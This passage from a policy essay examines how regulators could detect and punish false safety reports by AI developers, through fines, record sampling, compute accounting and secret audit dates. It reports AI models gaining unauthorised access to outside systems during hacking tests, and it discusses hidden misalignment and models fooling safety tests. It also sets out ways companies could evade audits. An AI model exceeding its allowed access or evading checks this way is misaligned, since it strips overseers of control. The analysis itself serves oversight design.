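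The EU's fines may also be well below the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice. If it fined the company a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, the company would still profit from the lie even if an audit were certain to happen and to detect it.

The maximum fine can also be too small for a fast-growing company, because it depends on the preceding year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If our $50 billion company had sold only $5 billion the year before, its maximum fine would also be $150 million.

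### What keeps penalties down

A company can't pay a fine larger than what it owns, and its shareholders usually don't have to cover the difference. This limit hardly matters for a developer with $50 billion in sales, which could survive a $3 billion fine. It matters more for a startup that will run out of money unless its next model sells. The startup stands to lose everything if it tells the truth and delays the release, so the threat of a ruinous fine adds little. In the deterrence condition, *G* is then the value of the whole company and the fine can't exceed it, so only near-certain detection would deter the startup.

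A catastrophe could also do more damage than any company could pay for. A pandemic could cost trillions. Franzen reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing of liabilities that insurance may not cover. This is a serious weakness in laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company that can't pay for the worst outcomes has too little reason to prevent them. It matters less for fines on false reports, which only have to outweigh the gain from lying. That is a reason to penalise a false report when an auditor finds it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

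Judges may object to very large fines for reporting offences. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash that he hadn't declared, and the government wanted to keep all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. A $12 billion fine for a $300 million lie would invite a similar challenge, although it is less settled whether the constitutional ban on excessive fines protects companies. The economic argument for the $12 billion fine is that most liars escape, but a judge may not consider that a good reason to punish one company so heavily. In Europe, fines must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

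Governments may also hesitate to cripple a company they need. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it. It paid $1.9 billion, but American prosecutors didn't put it on trial. The next year Eric Holder, the attorney general, told senators that some banks were so large that prosecuting them was difficult, because it might damage the economy. A government that uses a developer's models for defence, or worries about falling behind another country, might be similarly reluctant. The developer's lawyers would probably take the maximum fine less seriously as a result.

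### Changing the violation instead of stopping

A company that pays a small fine can also change what it does just enough that the regulator has to start again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this. A company decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and penalises it, the company can stop or pay to redesign the violation into a new form that the regulator then has to detect. When the penalty is capped, the model has three stable outcomes: the company complies from the start, breaks the rule until it is caught and then stops, or keeps redesigning the violation.

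Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing of every new model, and the state proves that the developer skipped it twice. The developer pays $1 million and rewrites the framework to promise outside testing of every "major" model. The state now has to establish which models are major and whether the developer tested them. Using invented figures for the gain and the delay, if skipping the tests is worth $10 million a month and each new case takes the state six months, the developer gains $60 million per case and pays a $1 million fine and some legal fees.

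More monitoring doesn't necessarily solve this. In the model, the company switches from constant redesign to stopping when caught only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount in monitoring. Below that threshold, the regulator may find more violations without reducing the harm. The threshold rises if the company uses AI to make redesigning cheaper, which AI developers are presumably well placed to do. If people have to review whatever the monitoring flags, false alarms can also take up the time they need for real violations.

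These results are theoretical and not based on data from companies, but they suggest that an AI law should penalise repeated evasion much more heavily than a first offence. New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine for later violations, but only to $3 million. The FRONTIER Act's provision for injunctions might help more, because a court could order a company to carry out the testing, and a company that ignored the order would risk contempt of court. The penalty sections of the state laws provide only for fines.

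### Sanctions that could cost more than a fine

Blocking a release is the best sanction for the example, because the company lied to release its model early. If a regulator discovers the lie in time and delays the model by as long as the lie would have saved, the company gains nothing from lying. Stopping sales can also be very expensive. If Anthropic had to withdraw all its models for about eight days, it would lose $1.5 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, as much as the EU fine in the example.

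The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, but only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Secretary therefore couldn't use an order simply to punish a false report. Rep. Trahan's office puts the penalty for disobeying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. If a two-month head start is worth $300 million, or $5 million a day, that penalty is large enough to remove the gain. A government that has just suspended a model is also likely to notice if the company keeps selling it.

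From 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, an amount Anthropic earns in about half a second.

Developers that sell shares to the public also face securities law. Anthropic, for example, has applied to sell shares under the Securities Act of 1933 (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). If a registration statement contains a materially false claim, investors can generally sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they usually have to show intent or recklessness. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring charges. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it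 had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. That is 200 times California's maximum fine, but less than the gain in the example.

Securities law protects investors, however, and investors never see the confidential reports that developers send to the states. Courts also often dismiss statements like "we are committed to safety" as too vague to mislead anyone. A developer's published test results are a better basis for a lawsuit than the general promises in its framework.

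Consumer-protection law has produced larger penalties. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading users about their privacy. The Commission could seek that much because Facebook was already under a 2012 order. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. This approach works better against companies that keep changing how they violate the rules than it does at deterring a first deception.

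Executives may worry more about prison than about a fine that shareholders pay. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company have had to certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring 20 years in prison. California and Illinois don't require anyone at a developer to certify a safety report in this way. The FRONTIER Act would require safety reports to be filed with the Department of Commerce, which could bring some personal risk because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. If executives had to certify safety reports, they might protect themselves by not asking about bad test results. A certification rule would therefore work better if the executive also had to confirm that the company had looked for certain problems.

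The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions lost goodwill among users as a risk alongside California's fines. In a 2008 study of 585 companies caught misstating their accounts, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that lost reputation cost the companies over 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties.

But a 2005 study of environmental violations by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no loss of reputation, since share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. A likely reason is that false accounts hurt the investors and lenders a company depends on, while pollution mostly hurts other people. A false claim that a model won't sabotage its users' code is more like false accounts, because customers would care a great deal. A false claim about safeguards against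 biological weapons is more like pollution, because most customers would find the model just as useful as before and the company might lose few of them.

All these losses count towards *F*, and together they could easily exceed the fine. In the example, if yearly audits find half of all lies, the total penalty must be $600 million. For a company worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), that is a 0.06 percent fall in its share price. Even a $1 million fine might have some value, because the attorney general has to file a lawsuit to collect it, and customers and investors would then learn what happened. How much they would care is uncertain, and a regulator can't set that part of the penalty.

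### Penalties that grow with the misstatement

A regulator could also set the fine according to how far a statement was from the truth. In October, deVadoss (2026) simulated such a penalty in *Conformance as a Distribution*. In the simulation, a company wants a certificate that its AI system fails on fewer than 5 percent of tasks. It declares what mix of tasks the system will handle, and an auditor tests 400 tasks drawn from that mix. The company can improve its chances by claiming that the system will mostly handle easy tasks.

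Later, the regulator sees which tasks the system really handled and charges a penalty that rises with the square of the difference from what the company stated. If the company overstated one type of task's share by 20 percentage points and understated another's by the same amount, the squared differences add up to 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, which the regulator multiplies by a penalty weight. If the certificate is worth $300 million and the weight is ten times that, or $3 billion, the misstatement costs the company an extra $240 million. An error of 5 points each way would cost only $15 million.

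deVadoss ran the simulation in 500 invented settings, with the company always choosing its most profitable declaration:

| Penalty weight, as a multiple of the certificate's value | Settings where the company told the truth | Chance of certifying a system that fails too often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.2% |

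At a weight of 10, the company still lied in about one setting in eight, but its lies were so small that bad systems hardly ever got a certificate, about as rarely as if every company had told the truth.

When the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, no finite weight on it guarantees complete honesty. Suppose each percentage point of exaggeration earns the company $1 million, while the penalty is $100,000 times the square of the exaggeration in points. One point earns $1 million and costs $100,000. The company does best at five points, which earn $5 million and cost $2.5 million. At ten points the penalty cancels the gain. Doubling the penalty cuts the most profitable exaggeration to 2.5 points, and larger penalties reduce it further but never to zero.

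The simulation uses only synthetic data and assumes that the regulator always sees a sample of the system's real tasks. If the regulator checked only half the time, it would have to double the penalty's weight to have the same effect. A fixed cap like California's $1 million would also make the penalty ineffective, because the penalty would stop growing long before it mattered to the company.

Scaling penalties to the size of the error could work for statements about things a regulator can count or measure, such as the number of safety tests a company ran or incidents it had. It would be hard to apply to a claim that safeguards are adequate, because nobody can measure how wrong such a claim is.

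It also works badly near a threshold. If a company may release any model that scores below 60 percent on a dangerous-capability test, reporting 59 instead of 61 is a tiny misstatement that could be worth the whole $300 million. The same problem appeared in the simulation, where the weight needed to make honesty the best choice was typically about 1.3 times the certificate's value but 939 times in the worst setting. deVadoss argues that the regulator can tolerate these cases because a system just over the threshold is only slightly worse than one just under it. That is reasonable if the threshold is a rough guide to danger, but if crossing it is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, the penalty should depend on what the company gained by avoiding them.

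## Can sampling work when only a few companies are regulated?

Choosing companies at random makes little sense when there are only about ten of them. Auditors can instead sample records at random inside each company. This can work well, but only for claims about things that happen often, and only if the list of records is complete and the company doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will open.

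### Sampling companies

Suppose there are five large developers, one of them files false reports, and the regulator audits one company a year at random. Even if auditors catch every lie, the regulator has only a 20 percent chance of catching that company in a given year. The chance that the company escapes audit for three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so the chance of catching it within three years is 49 percent. If auditors catch only half of all lies, the three-year chance falls to 27 percent.

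The regulator could improve these odds by auditing all five companies before repeating any. It would then have a 60 percent chance of reaching the liar within three years and would be certain to reach it within five. But each company would know after its audit that it was safe until the next cycle.

The savings are small compared with what the regulator gives up. If an audit costs $5 million (an invented figure), auditing one company instead of five saves $20 million a year. But it also makes the penalty needed to deter lying five times as large. In the earlier example of a $300 million lie, if audits find half of all lies, that penalty is twice the EU's maximum fine.

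One audit a year also can't show how common false reports are in the industry. If one of the five companies is audited and found honest, the share that misreport could still be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent. Finding a second honest company narrows the range only to 0 to 60 percent. Chance differences in who gets picked mostly average out over 100 tax returns, but not over one or two companies. Auditing all five would give an exact answer, but the regulator would no longer be sampling companies.

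The most serious problem is the false report that nobody checks. A tax agency can tolerate missing most false returns, because each one costs the public a little money and the agency mainly cares about the total. But a single false report about a dangerous model could matter more than every other report that year. In the example, the regulator would fail to catch it that year four times out of five.

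Random selection of companies is still useful as a supplement to yearly audits. A regulator that visits every company once a year could also pick one at random for a surprise second visit, so that no developer could relax completely after the first.

### Sampling records inside each company

A large developer creates far more records than an auditor could read, and several kinds would suit sampling:

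| Records | A question that a sample could answer |
|---|---|
| Incident tickets | How often do staff rate an incident as less serious than the company's rules require? |
| Evaluation runs | How often does a reported score differ from the score in the test's own log? |
| Training jobs | How often does a job start without the approval that the safety framework requires? |
| Logs of internal model use | How often do staff use an unreleased model with monitoring switched off? |

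Suppose the company keeps 10,000 logs of internal use, one for each session, and monitoring was off in 1 percent of them. An auditor who draws 299 logs at random has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of those sessions. If monitoring was off in only one session, the chance is 299 in 10,000, or about 3 percent. The chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how many there are:

| Faulty records among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one |
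|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

Sampling is a good way to test claims about frequent conduct. A company that says "Our staff review safety alerts within a day" has hundreds or thousands of chances to break that rule. If it often does, a modest sample will almost certainly include some violations, and the auditor can estimate the total.

Other claims depend on a single result, such as "the model scored below the danger threshold before release" or "nobody has copied the model's weights". The auditor has to go straight to the relevant record and trace it through the company's other systems. For a test score, that might mean checking which version of the model the test used, when the test ran, and whether anyone ran it several times and reported only the best result.

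The auditor should take a sample from every company instead of one large sample from a single company. Faults are likely to cluster, since one developer may have much weaker procedures than the others. Drawing 1,495 logs from one company would give a very precise picture of it but no information about the other four. Drawing 299 from each of the five uses the same number of logs and has a good chance of exposing the weak one. It also lets the regulator estimate how often a fault occurs across the industry, which it could not do by sampling only some companies, as long as it weights each company's result by its number of logs.

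### Records that aren't on the list

These percentages hold only if the auditor draws from a complete list. If a company has 10,050 logs and gives the auditor a list of 10,000, the auditor could read every listed log and find none of the missing 50.

An auditor can look for gaps by starting from something the company would find hard to hide. If the company's software numbers incident tickets in order, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 needs an explanation. Computing work is especially useful for this because every training run and test uses chips and electricity, which an inspector can count and measure.

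*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of this idea. It examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, so it assumes a much more determined cheat than most regulators will face. It divides verification into two parts, checking that the computing work a party declares is accurately reported and follows the rules, and checking that the party has no large undeclared work. Because a cheat will pick whichever part is easier to fool, the paper treats a verification system as about as strong as its weakest part.

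### Re-running random pieces of computing work

An inspector can check declared work by repeating some of it. A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is very close to the second. The inspector can test a model already in use by sending it a random sample of past prompts and comparing its answers with those on record.

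Repeating a sample of training segments tests whether the work happened as declared, which an auditor can't establish by reading the paperwork. But a sample can easily miss a single false segment. For example, a company could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one, so that only the segment at the join is false. An inspector who repeats ten of 1,000 segments would have a 1 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

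A company could also write code that appears to train a model but instead loads a result computed earlier. Requiring the company to use its training data in a verifiably random order makes this harder, but that rule doesn't suit forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and new tricks are likely.

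*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a working system for a smaller version of the problem. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on the customer's own data. The customer never sees the model's weights and can't tell whether the company did the work. Their system, AFTUNE, has four steps:

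1. The company divides the job into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps of training.
2. During training, it saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer a hash of them. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it.
3. Once training is over, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. Secure hardware at the company repeats the calculations in those blocks and tells the customer whether the results match.

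The order of the steps matters because the company commits to a record of all the blocks before it learns which ones the customer will check. If the customer starts checking before training ends, the company may notice a pattern and cheat where checks seem less likely.

If the company has altered 100 out of 1,000 blocks, checking ten gives about a 65 percent chance of finding one. Jin and colleagues also calculated the chance of catching particular kinds of cheating on a model with 8 billion parameters. Skipping a quarter of the training steps affects many blocks, so checking 5 percent of them catches it 87 percent of the time. Changing 10 percent of the model's parameters at a single step affects so few blocks that checking half of them all catches it only half the time.

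Sampling works much better when auditors know where a lie would have to appear. If a company tampers with 10 percent of its training data, checking a random 20 percent of blocks finds the tampering 36 percent of the time. Checking fewer blocks, but only those where data enters the model, finds it 98 percent of the time. Auditors of AI developers could apply the same reasoning to other records. For example, sampling tickets just below the reporting threshold would be a better way to find out whether staff play down incidents than sampling all tickets equally.

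AFTUNE slowed training by 11 to 36 percent for the two language models in the experiment, depending on the size of the blocks. That may be acceptable to a customer with a small job, but a developer would strongly resist it for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The system verifies only that the company did the calculations it promised.

Re-running a frontier developer's work would require access to its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it would be hard for rival states to build a data centre that both trust with such material. They also point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A domestic regulator should therefore have an easier job, because its auditors could watch the work being re-run on the developer's own machines, although they would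 have to make sure that the developer hadn't tampered with those machines.

### Accounting for all the computing capacity

Repeating declared work doesn't reveal work that the company never declared. To check for undeclared work, an inspector can add up all the computing the company's chips could have done and see whether the declared jobs explain nearly all of it. Scher and Thiergart describe the final step as showing that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

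Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that run all year, which gives it 876 million chip-hours. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses half of that capacity, a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, or 6 percent of the total. If the declared jobs explain 90 percent of the chip-hours, the other 10 percent could hide a frontier training run, so the developer has to account for nearly all of its chip-hours.

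That is difficult because chips do different amounts of work in an hour. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may use anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of their capacity, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code. They suggest three ways to estimate how much of the capacity the declared jobs explain:

- **Assume that every job ran efficiently.** Any chip-hours beyond what an efficient job would need then count as unexplained. An honest company with slow code could fail this test.
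- **Estimate the number of operations from electricity use.** The relationship between the two is complicated, and it varies with the type of work and even with temperature.
- **Compare patterns of power use.** Each declared job should have a recognisable pattern, which the inspector can look for in the meter readings. A company might find a way to imitate it.

A company can also cheat by exaggerating its declared work. For instance, it could claim to have run a job twice after running it only once, and use the spare chip-hours for a secret job. Much of the equipment needed to make these checks secure doesn't exist yet.

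The company might also have chips that the inspector doesn't know about. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes random visits to data centres to check that exported chips are still where they should be. If someone moved a randomly chosen chip, about 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting it within six months. The visits would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or about 0.005 percent of the price of the chips. So few visits are enough because one visit can cover thousands of chips. American developers also rent much of their computing capacity, and a regulator could compare their declarations with the cloud providers' bills.

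Computing accounts help only with work that uses a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A safety test with an embarrassing result might take a few hundred chip-hours, too few to notice in the accounts, and deciding not to open an incident ticket takes no computing. In such cases, an auditor has to rely on other records, such as monitoring alerts, and on employees who speak up.

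### How the US inspects its largest audit firms

The PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms, has a problem similar to an AI regulator's, because a few large firms do much of the important work. It inspects every large firm and reviews a sample of each one's work.

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and generally at least once every three years if it audits fewer, according to the board's *Basics of Inspections*. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) put 11 firms in the yearly group. That is about as many as there are large AI developers. Congress wrote the intervals into law (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*), so the PCAOB can't quietly stop inspecting when money is short.

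PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits at each firm, and the firm has no say in which audits are selected. Inspectors choose most of the audits because they seem risky, and pick the rest at random so that firms can't predict the choice. In 2024 they inspected over 230 firms and reviewed more than 900 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. In 2021 the Center for Audit Quality reported that the PCAOB planned to choose more audits at random and to look at parts of them that it had rarely examined before.

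An AI regulator could copy most of the PCAOB's approach. It would visit each large developer every year, read the full file on major releases, and select other records partly by risk and partly at random. It should also state the limits of its findings, as the PCAOB does. The PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures* warn readers not to take an inspection report as assurance that the rest of a firm's work is free of problems.

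PCAOB inspectors have the advantage of starting with a complete list of audits. An audit firm can't easily conceal that it audited a particular company, because its signed opinion is public. An AI regulator wouldn't have a comparable list of training runs or incidents.

### The KPMG leak

The system depends on firms not knowing which audits inspectors will choose. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior staff at the firm, one of the four largest in accounting, learned between 2015 and 2017 which of its audits would be inspected.

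KPMG was under pressure because inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits they examined in 2013. It hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to inspect the firm for the PCAOB. Sweet brought the confidential list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015 and its criteria for choosing them, and one of his new bosses told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files on all but two of the audits. But the firm could still prepare its partners for the inspectors' questions. It also gave the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant it had hired to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose in future.

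The next list reached KPMG while it could still change its audit files. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already published its opinions on these companies' accounts, but auditors at that time had 45 days after publication to finish assembling their files. Staff reviewed the files on seven banks and suggested changes before the deadline. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the work was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

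Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' allowances for bad loans. In 2016 they did not criticise its work on the general allowance, and they cited two of the audits they reviewed as examples of high quality. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected its audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on allowances in six of them.

KPMG obtained another list in 2017, this time while the audits were still under way. The scheme ended because one partner became suspicious after being warned about an inspection, and her concerns reached the firm's management. The PCAOB's own checks didn't uncover it. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the firm's $50 million penalty also covered widespread cheating on internal training exams.

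The criminal cases were less successful. Prosecutors won fraud convictions against six people, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*, but the case began to fail in 2023. After another court ruling, the government conceded that it hadn't proved that the inspection plans were "property", as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains, and asked the court to dismiss the remaining cases. A legislature that sets up AI audits should probably make it an offence to leak or use a confidential audit selection, instead of relying on general fraud law.

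The simplest protection against leaks is to select the sample late. If the auditor draws it on the morning of the visit, there is no list to leak beforehand. Random selection also makes the sample hard to predict. KPMG could learn from the PCAOB's criteria because most selections followed a pattern, but knowing that a computer will pick 299 logs at random doesn't help anyone guess which ones.

The company's records should also be locked before the draw. KPMG now locks its files within two business days. A developer could go further and send the regulator a hash of its logs and incident tickets every week, as in AFTUNE. The hash would not reveal their contents, but an auditor could later use it to check whether anyone had changed them. This also makes it safe to use a public seed for the draw, because by the time the company learns the result, it can't change the records unnoticed.

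The replacement inspections suggest a way to detect a leak. A regulator could draw a small second sample after the main visit and compare the two. If the first set of records is nearly perfect and the second is full of faults, someone probably knew about the first sample in advance.

The leak is also a reason to be careful with good inspection results. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reported better results for the six largest firms, and Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reported continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. Inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect for their risk, so the deficiency rate, like the results of targeted tax audits, is a poor guide to audits in general, though these may well have improved. Randomly selected audits are a better guide, but only if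 the selections stay secret.

People may leak for ordinary reasons. The SEC found that Wada and another PCAOB employee passed on some of the information while looking for jobs at KPMG. AI auditors will face the same temptation, so as few people as possible should know the selection in advance. This restriction should also apply to any assessors embedded at the company.

### Choosing when to audit

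A company can exploit a predictable audit date as well as a predictable list. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports one figure, such as the share of cases its system handles correctly, in each of 12 successive rounds. In some rounds an auditor learns the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap between it and the reported figure is too big to be chance.

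One simulated company exaggerates by 5 percentage points in every round. Another tries to be honest whenever it expects an audit and exaggerates the rest of the time. The table shows the average round in which the auditor caught each of them, counting the first round as zero:

| Audit schedule | Always exaggerates | Honest when it expects an audit |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 5 | 5.0 | Never caught |
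| Every third round, starting in round 2 | 2.0 | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never caught |
| Four random rounds, kept secret | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Random audits look faster than regular ones in the first column mostly because the regular schedule happens to start in round 2. If its first audit were equally likely to fall in round 0, 1 or 2, regular audits would catch the exaggerator in round 1 on average.

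The second column, which is more important, shows that random audits caught the company in every simulation when the dates were secret but were useless once the company knew the dates. With secret dates, the company could escape only by guessing all four audited rounds and being honest in them, and there are 495 possible combinations. A regulator can therefore publish its method and even the number of audits, as long as it keeps the dates secret.

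Secret dates don't stop every trick. The auditor in the simulation allows for chance by ignoring any difference smaller than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is here the reported share and *n* is the number of cases behind it. With a share of 50 percent and 1,000 cases, the allowance is 3.1 points, so an exaggeration of 5 points stands out. A company that bases its report on only 100 cases raises the allowance to 9.8 points, and the same exaggeration passes even in rounds with an audit. Burnat and Davidson found that a minimum number of cases solves this, though it would also flag a company that honestly had few cases to report. A developer could try the same thing by running a dangerous-capability test on 100 questions instead of 1,000.

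The simulation tests audit plans and provides no evidence about how companies behave. All the data is synthetic, the auditor always learns the exact truth, and the company loses nothing when caught. The company also fixes its strategy at the start. A cleverer company would count the audits, and after the fourth it would know that it could exaggerate freely in every remaining round.

A regulator can avoid that last problem by giving every month the same chance of an audit, regardless of what happened in earlier months. With a one in three chance each month, a company would average four audits a year and could not use past audits to predict the next one. There would still be a 0.8 percent chance of no audits in a given year, so the regulator should also keep a fixed yearly visit.

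## Would an auditor recognise a false safety claim?

An auditor can read a file that contains a false statement and not notice it. How often that happens depends on the detection rate, *d*, which is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the falsehoods that auditors missed. Tax researchers have come closest to compiling such a list.

### What tax examiners miss

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of 105,167 random IRS audits for the 2006 to 2013 tax years with what the agency had learned in other ways. The audits found that people had failed to report 4.0 percent of their true income. The share was between 4 and 5 percent for most income groups, but under 1 percent for the richest 0.01 percent. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the richest Americans reported their income more fully than most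 other people did.

The study concludes that examiners missed most of what the richest people were hiding. Between 2009 and 2012 the IRS ran programmes that led people to disclose secret foreign accounts. Random audits had rarely found such accounts, even when the person audited had one.

Examiners also missed income from private businesses. Many American businesses pass their profits to their owners, who report them on their own returns. Such businesses earned up to half of the taxable income of the very richest people, but an examiner auditing an owner usually didn't check whether the business had reported its income correctly. When the IRS randomly audited a small number of the businesses themselves, it found that about 20 percent of their net income was unreported, five times as much as the audits of individuals had found.

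An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by accepting a contractor's work without checking it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. An auditor who checked only the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the model was offline.

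Guyton and colleagues also explain why better-hidden evasion is more common among rich taxpayers. They extend Allingham and Sandmo's model by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. Suppose a foreign shell company costs $50,000 to set up (an invented figure). That could be worth paying for someone evading $2 million of tax, but not for someone evading $20,000. The IRS also audits rich people more often, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment. Raising *p* can therefore lower *d*, at least for those who can afford to hide things well, including frontier developers.

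### Estimating what auditors didn't find

The IRS assumes that its examiners miss some unreported income. It officially estimates that people failed to report 11 percent of their income in these years. By that estimate, the random audits found only a little over a third of the unreported income.

The agency raises the figure from 4 to 11 percent using detection-controlled estimation, which relies on differences between examiners. Suppose two examiners each audit 100 similar returns. One finds an average of $1,000 in missing income per return and the other finds $400, so the second examiner probably missed about $600 per return. A statistical model makes this comparison across many examiners, adjusts for differences between their cases, and estimates what the audits would have found if every examiner had been as thorough as the best.

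There are several reasons to doubt the result. If even the best examiner misses foreign accounts, the comparison can't reveal them. An examiner who wrongly rejects valid deductions will look thorough. One who gets more suspicious returns may look better than the rest, unless the model fully accounts for the difference.

The correction also does little to identify who earned the missing income. Guyton and colleagues found that it makes estimates of how evasion is distributed much more uncertain. This matters for a long-running dispute over inequality. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman think top incomes in America have risen much faster than Gerald Auten and David Splinter think they have, partly because the two groups allocate unreported income differently. Zucman also co-wrote the audit study.

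The study applies its own correction for foreign accounts and private businesses, using low, middle and high sets of assumptions. Total unreported income rises by only 11 to 29 percent, but the top 1 percent's share of it rises from 11.4 percent to between about 20 and 44 percent. Even with over 100,000 audits, the researchers can't estimate more precisely how much the richest people hide.

Guyton and colleagues stress that these limits come from the procedures examiners followed at the time and are not inherent to random audits. An AI regulator's random sample would likewise measure only the falsehoods its auditors can find. If they find that 2 percent of safety statements are false, the true figure could be much higher, and the most carefully hidden falsehoods are the most likely to be missed.

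### Facts and judgements

How likely an auditor is to recognise a false statement depends on what could contradict it:

| Statement | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "We tested the final version of the model" | The test log, and the model file that the test loaded |
| "We reported the incident within 15 days" | The date of the first staff message about it |
| "The model had no internet access during testing" | Network records from every test |
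| "Our monitoring would notice if a model sabotaged our research" | Staged attempts at sabotage, though real ones may look different |
| "The risk of a catastrophe is low" | No single record |

A competent auditor who has the records should usually judge the statements near the top correctly, though even facts can be hard to establish when there are a great many records.

Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. An AI agent searched for the relevant transcripts and missed some. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident in them. If Anthropic had said in July that there had been three incidents, it would have been wrong, even though it would have believed the claim and based it on a large search.

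The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches each incident only half the time would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also already knew about these four, so they were probably easier to find than a new kind of incident would be.

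Judgements are harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models. The report rates such misalignment "unlikely" on the basis of two of the arguments and "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of the other two.

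An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the experiments and reported the results correctly. Whether four arguments of this strength together justify "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If two tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of dangerous models will get past both. If models use the same trick to fool both tests, the same 20 percent will get past both.

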